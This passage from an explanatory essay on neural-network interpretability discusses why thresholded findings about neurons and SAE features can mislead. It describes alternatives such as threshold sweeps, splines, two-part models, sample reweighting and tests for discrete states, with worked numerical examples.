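2. For each cut, compute the average activation below it, ℓ, and above it, r. Keep the pair that harms the task least.
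3. Gradually replace the node's graded output with a step that gives ℓ below the midpoint (ℓ + r)/2 and r above it.

Suppose a node's activations range from 0 to 8 and the best candidate cut is at 4, where the activations below average 0.5 and those above average 6.5. The step then starts with a cut at 3.5, midway between the two averages, and outputs either 0.5 or 6.5. This is much gentler than setting everything below a cut to zero, because both output levels are chosen to suit the node. It is still closer to measuring an existing model than to designing a new one, because the weights come from a model trained without steps.

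Gao and colleagues report that they could often, but not always, binarize a task's circuit in this way. All the circuits started from the same loss of 0.15, and the average loss after binarizing was very noisy across models. It tended to be lower in models with more total parameters and, at a fixed total size, in models with more nonzero weights. The second trend is surprising because more nonzero weights made the circuits larger and, by the researchers' main measure, less interpretable.

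The researchers don't explain the second trend, but averaging could produce it. If a node adds up n inputs of similar size and binarizing gives each an independent error, the relative error of the sum shrinks by a factor of √n, so sixteen inputs would have a quarter of the relative error of one. A model with more connections can also spread a graded quantity over several nodes with different thresholds. When each node has very few connections, a single node may have to represent the whole quantity by the size of its activation. The researchers set the number of active nodes separately, usually at one in four, so the trend concerns the number of connections.

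Some nodes clearly had more than two states. One typically took one value outside a list, another inside a list, and a third inside a nested list. Others help the model attend to recent tokens, and their values grew steadily through the text. Gao and colleagues consider such nodes understandable, so a node that cannot be binarized may still be interpretable.

A two-state description of the circuit that counts brackets can miss the graded quantity that the model calculates before making a yes-or-no decision. To determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two, the model detects opening brackets, averages the detector's output over the preceding tokens, and stores the result as the size of a single channel's activation. A later component applies a threshold to this value to determine whether the list is nested.

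Because that quantity is an average, Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute it. Two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.10, but in 100 tokens they give only 0.02, less than the 0.05 from a single bracket in 20 tokens. When they tested the full model on long nested lists, it wrongly closed them with one bracket, and its errors varied with the size of the channel's activation. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, whose weights are mostly nonzero.

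## How to reanalyse a result without its threshold

Researchers can usually retest a thresholded finding with little compute, because every mask, top-k list or firing count is derived from graded activations that they can recompute. The best method depends on the claim and on how the activations are distributed.

### Sweeping the cut

The simplest check is to repeat the analysis at many thresholds and report every result. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good example. Boltz-1 predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other molecules. To save work, the researchers passed only SAE features with a stability score above 0.5 to a judge, which decided whether each one was interpretable. They chose 0.5 in advance because it was a round number, then reported what would have happened at other thresholds.

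Without the filter, the judge had to examine 8.3 features for each interpretable one it found. Every cut tried between 0.35 and 0.70 reduced this to between 1.6 and 2.8, so the filter's benefit doesn't depend on the exact cut in that range. Below about 0.25 the filter removed few features, and above 0.75 fewer than six were left. The precise figures are less certain because there were only 17 interpretable features to find. At a cut of 0.60, for example, the filter passed 11 features, 7 of them interpretable.

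*Concept-Monitor* (Khan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2023) varied a threshold on neurons' similarity scores rather than on their activations. The method tracks which concepts an image network's neurons match during training, and it counts a neuron as interpretable if its similarity to its best-matching concept exceeds a value τ. Raising τ reduced the number of interpretable neurons, and a very high τ left some layers with none. At both τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.3, however, later layers had more neurons matched to objects and scenes than earlier layers did. The published sweep covers only the end of training, so it supports this comparison between layers but not the claim that complex concepts become more common as training progresses.

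A sweep can also change what a researcher reads from an activation. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, start with the activation that one input produces and collect other inputs whose activations lie within a distance ε of it. Whatever these inputs have in common is their estimate of the information in the activation. They tried this on a small model that adds three-digit numbers, using the sum 550 + 737:

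- With a small ε, the first number always began with 5 and the second with 7.
- With a larger ε, the order could be reversed, as in 710 + 571.
- With a still larger ε, all that remained was that one of the numbers began with 5.

Huang and colleagues describe these readings as "in alignment" because they differ only in detail. Some agreement is inevitable, since a small ε selects a subset of the inputs that a larger one selects, and anything true of every input in the larger set is also true of the subset. A researcher can't tell from the sweep which level of detail the model uses, and has to change the activation and observe the output to find out.

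The same study shows why a list of nearest neighbours is not enough, since it can reflect differences too small for the model to use. For the activation at the plus sign in 982 + 347, most of the closest inputs also began with 98, which suggested that the activation stored those digits. But no two inputs in the task had activations more than 0.0184 apart, and when Huang and colleagues replaced the activation with its average, the model's output hardly changed.

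A result can be stable across a sweep of thresholds and still be wrong. In the snow and mountain example, thresholding snow at any value produces a false effect of mountains, so a sweep would make that effect seem real.

Comparing units also requires setting their thresholds on a common scale. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) found that maximum activation varied widely between features, so one fixed threshold might exclude one feature entirely and include nearly all of another's activations. The researchers therefore counted a feature as active when its activation was at least 20% of its own maximum over 17.5 million tokens.

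This helps, but a common feature has more chances to reach an extreme value than a rare one. Suppose two features' active values follow the same exponential distribution, but one feature is active on 1% of those tokens and the other on 0.001%. Their expected maxima are about 12.6 and 5.7 times the average active value, so the 20% rule keeps 8% of the common feature's activations and 32% of the rare one's.

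### Replacing bins with a curve

A spline describes a graded relation without dividing the range into separate groups. The simplest kind joins straight lines at chosen points called knots. With knots at k₁ and k₂, the curve for activation a is

f(a) = b₀ + b₁a + b₂(a − k₁)₊ + b₃(a − k₂)₊,

where (x)₊ equals x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The slope is b₁ up to the first knot, b₁ + b₂ between the knots and b₁ + b₂ + b₃ beyond the second. Harrell, writing for Vanderbilt University Medical Center, recommends restricted cubic splines, which bend smoothly between the knots and are straight beyond the outermost ones.

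*Against quantiles* compares splines with bins for estimating the risk of prostate cancer from levels of PSA, a protein in the blood. Risk kept rising among the men with the highest levels, but dividing the men into quarters hid this because it gave the whole top quarter one average risk. For nearly a third of the men, the average differed from the true risk by more than 5%. The spline followed the true curve much more closely.

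Splines would suit neuron 136 in ResNet-50, which seemed to respond to dogs at moderate activations and snow at high ones. A researcher could fit one curve for the probability of a dog and another for the probability of snow. In an invented example, the log-odds of a dog are −3 + a − 2.5(a − 3)₊, where a is the activation. The probability of a dog is then 5% at an activation of 0, 50% at 3 and 5% again at 5, a rise and fall that a single cut can't represent.

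Knot placement matters most at the ends. If the last knot is at the 95th percentile, a restricted spline is a straight line above it, although most published explanations come from that range. Adding a knot further out helps only if there are enough strongly activating examples to fit it. For a feature that is zero on 99% of inputs, knots at ordinary percentiles would all fall on zero.

### Whether a feature fires, and how strongly

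A standard method for data with many zeros, such as rainfall or insurance claims, is a two-part model, also called a hurdle model. It uses one equation for whether the value is above zero and another for its size when it is. *MAST* applies such a model to gene activity in single cells and summarises each difference between groups of cells with a pair of coefficients.

Take an invented SAE feature and let S be the share of an image patch covered by snow, from 0 to 1. Let Z be 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it doesn't, and let A be its activation when it fires. The two equations are

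ln(P(Z = 1) / P(Z = 0)) = −5 + 6S

ln A = 0 + 0.7S + e,

where e is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5. Taking the logarithm of A, an option that *Two-Part and Related Regression Models for Longitudinal Data* describes, makes skewed positive values closer to normal.

| Snow cover | Chance of firing | Average activation when firing | Average over all patches |
|---|---|---|---|
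| 0% | 0.7% | 1.13 | 0.008 |
| 50% | 12% | 1.61 | 0.19 |
| 100% | 73% | 2.28 | 1.67 |

Going from half snow to full snow makes the feature six times as likely to fire but only 1.4 times as strong when it fires, so firing counts capture most of its relation to snow. If the 0.7 were zero, binarizing would lose nothing about snow, although the activation's size could still carry information about something else. If the 6 were zero, the feature would fire equally often with and without snow, and a firing count would miss the relation completely.

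The second equation describes only the inputs on which the feature fires, so it can understate how informative activation strength is. Suppose a ReLU feature's value before the cutoff is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and snow raises the average from −2 to 0. The average activation when the feature fires rises only from 0.37 to 0.80, because without snow the feature fires only when noise pushes its value unusually high.

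*The variable selection of two-part regression model for semicontinuous data* lists the Tobit model as an alternative to the two-part model. The Tobit model treats zeros as hidden low values of one underlying quantity, which is how a ReLU feature works. Unlike a rainfall researcher, an interpretability researcher can observe that quantity, by recording the feature's value before the encoder sets it to zero, and fit a curve to it.

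Tokens from the same text also tend to resemble one another, so treating them as independent makes the estimates in both equations look more precise than they are. Two-part models for repeated measurements on the same person handle this by giving each person a random adjustment in both equations, and the same approach would work for texts.

### Reweighting a biased sample

When ratings are expensive, a researcher may have only a sample that mixes top and random examples. In principle, the researcher can correct for this mixture by weighting each input by p/q, where p is the input's share of the whole collection and q is the probability of sampling it.

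Consider 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones, and assume that none of the random ones is also in the top 0.2%. The top group represents 0.2% of the collection, so each of its inputs gets a weight of 0.002/25. The others each get 0.998/25. The usual formula for the effective sample size gives

(sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights) = 25 / (0.002² + 0.998²) ≈ 25.

The 25 top examples add almost nothing to an average over all inputs. They matter more for a correlation, because strong activations contribute more to the variance. But if activations follow an exponential distribution, the top 0.2% account for only 8% of the variance, and the 25 random inputs have to represent the rest.

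The estimate can also be very unstable. The explanation of the earlier unit, which is on for exactly 0.2% of inputs, covers those inputs and an equal number of wrong ones. The true correlation is 0.71, but 95% of samples contain none of the wrong inputs and still give a reweighted correlation of 1. Nearly all the others contain exactly one, which stands for 4% of the collection and lowers the correlation to 0.21, so the reweighted score is almost never close to the true value.

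Choosing the inputs better works much better than repairing a poor sample. In their study of crowdsourced ratings, Oikarinen and colleagues first have SigLIP guess how likely each image is to contain the concept. They then sample images with probability proportional to

|activation × SigLIP's guess| + 0.001,

with both quantities rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sample therefore includes images that SigLIP thinks fit the explanation but that don't activate the neuron, which a top-and-random sample would rarely contain. After reweighting, the method needed about 30 times fewer rated images than random sampling for the same accuracy. If SigLIP misses a concept, though, the images it overlooks are rarely sampled and have large weights when they are, so the estimate becomes noisy.

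Their study also removes a less obvious threshold, the majority vote among raters. Individual raters were wrong 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 1% of images and two of three raters say it is present, the probability that they are right is only 6% by Bayes' rule, but a majority vote labels the concept as present. Even when all three agree, the probability is 75%. Using these probabilities instead of votes reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

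### Testing for two states

Before relying on a threshold, a researcher can test whether a unit has two states by fitting its activations with one bell curve and then with a mixture of two. Researchers often compare the two fits using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

Skewed data can mislead this test. One bell curve can't fit a long tail, so the model adds a second, wider curve, even if all the data come from a single group. In *Class enumeration false positive in skew-t family of continuous growth mixture models*, Guerra-Peña, García-Batista and colleagues (2020) simulated repeated measurements on a single group of 3,200 people. BIC never selected two groups when the data were normal, but it did in 86% of runs with mild skew (a skewness of 1) and in all runs with a skewness of 1.6. An exponential distribution has a skewness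 of 2, so the test would probably give false positives for many neurons too.

Large samples make the problem worse. For a single variable, a second bell curve adds three parameters, and its BIC advantage is about 2nD − 3 ln n, where n is the number of activations and D is the average improvement in log-likelihood per activation. If slight skew makes D equal to 0.01, one curve has the better BIC by 12 points with 200 activations. Two curves have the better BIC by 40 points with 3,200 activations, and by almost 20,000 with a million.

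Allowing each group to be skewed avoids much of this. When Guerra-Peña and colleagues used a skewed, heavy-tailed curve instead of a normal one, they found no sample size at which BIC favoured two groups. For SAE features, the exact zeros need to be handled separately first, because no smooth curve fits the spike at zero.

Psychologists developed taxometric methods for the same question. One of them, MAMBAC ("mean above minus below a cut"), is a threshold sweep. It sorts cases by one measurement, then, at every cut, subtracts the mean of a second measurement below the cut from its mean above. If there are two states, the difference is largest near the boundary between them. If both measurements are graded and normally distributed, the difference is smallest in the middle.

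| Share above the cut | Two equally common states, 5 standard deviations apart | Graded, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 50% | 4.9 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 1.7 |

This requires more than one measurement of the same thing. *Clarifying Boundaries of Binge Eating Disorder and Psychiatric Comorbidity* states the usual conditions. Each measurement should separate the supposed groups by at least 1.25 standard deviations, and the measurements should be much less correlated within each group than in the full sample. Related units in one network may not meet the second condition, because they share much of their computation.

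Top-and-random samples are especially unsuitable for these tests. In *Categories or dimensions?*, Toffalini, Calderan and colleagues (2026) simulated a single graded trait with three noisy measurements. They combined 1,000 random people with 1,000 from the top 1%, as happens when researchers recruit patients separately. On an index where 0 means graded and 1 means two classes, the median across 1,000 simulations was 0.88, and no result was below 0.80. Mixture modelling also indicated two groups. With 2,000 random people instead, the median was 0.47, which is inconclusive, and mixture modelling correctly indicated one group.

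Even two well-separated classes may not differ in practice. *WriteSAE* (2026) divided 316 SAE features into two classes by how closely they matched the updates that a language model writes to its memory, and BIC favoured two classes over one by 296 points. But when the researchers substituted the features for the model's own updates, the success rates for the two classes were 89.0% and 91.4%, a difference that chance could explain.

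A unit can also have two states when its histogram has only one peak. This happens when the states are equally common, have the same normal spread, and have averages less than two standard deviations apart. Some SAE features do have two visible peaks, and *ContextBench* (2025) included several in its test set because earlier work had described them as particularly high quality. A unit can also have more than two states, as does the bracket-counting node that Gao and colleagues found. Their step-function test checks for discrete states more directly than a histogram does.

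### A short procedure

1. State the claim precisely. "This neuron detects snow" could mean that its strongest activations fall on snow, that it responds to most snow, or that its activation rises with the amount of snow.
2. Decide whether the claim concerns all inputs or only strong activations. A claim about what a neuron contributes to the network usually concerns all of them, since the top images account for only a small share of a typical neuron's effect, as Oikarinen and Weng found.
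3. Fix the cut and its scale before seeing the result. If the data have to determine the cut, test it on new data.
4. Report a continuous version beside the thresholded one. This can be a correlation over all inputs, a spline or, for a feature that is mostly zero, a two-part model.

If the continuous result is stronger, the threshold has probably discarded useful information. If the thresholded result is stronger, the unit may have two states, but a curved relationship, chance or a biased sample could also explain it. Plotting the concept against the full range of activation often helps distinguish these explanations.

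A threshold is legitimate when the claim is about extreme activations. For example, a Network Dissection label fairly describes a unit's top 0.5% of activations, as long as it isn't presented as a description of the whole unit.

A cut is also legitimate when someone has to make a yes-or-no decision. Toffalini and colleagues point out that a clinic needs a threshold for offering treatment even if symptoms vary continuously. The relative harm of the two possible errors can then determine the cut. If missing a dangerous message is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. A graded model of the feature's activation provides that probability, and the cut is applied only at the final step.
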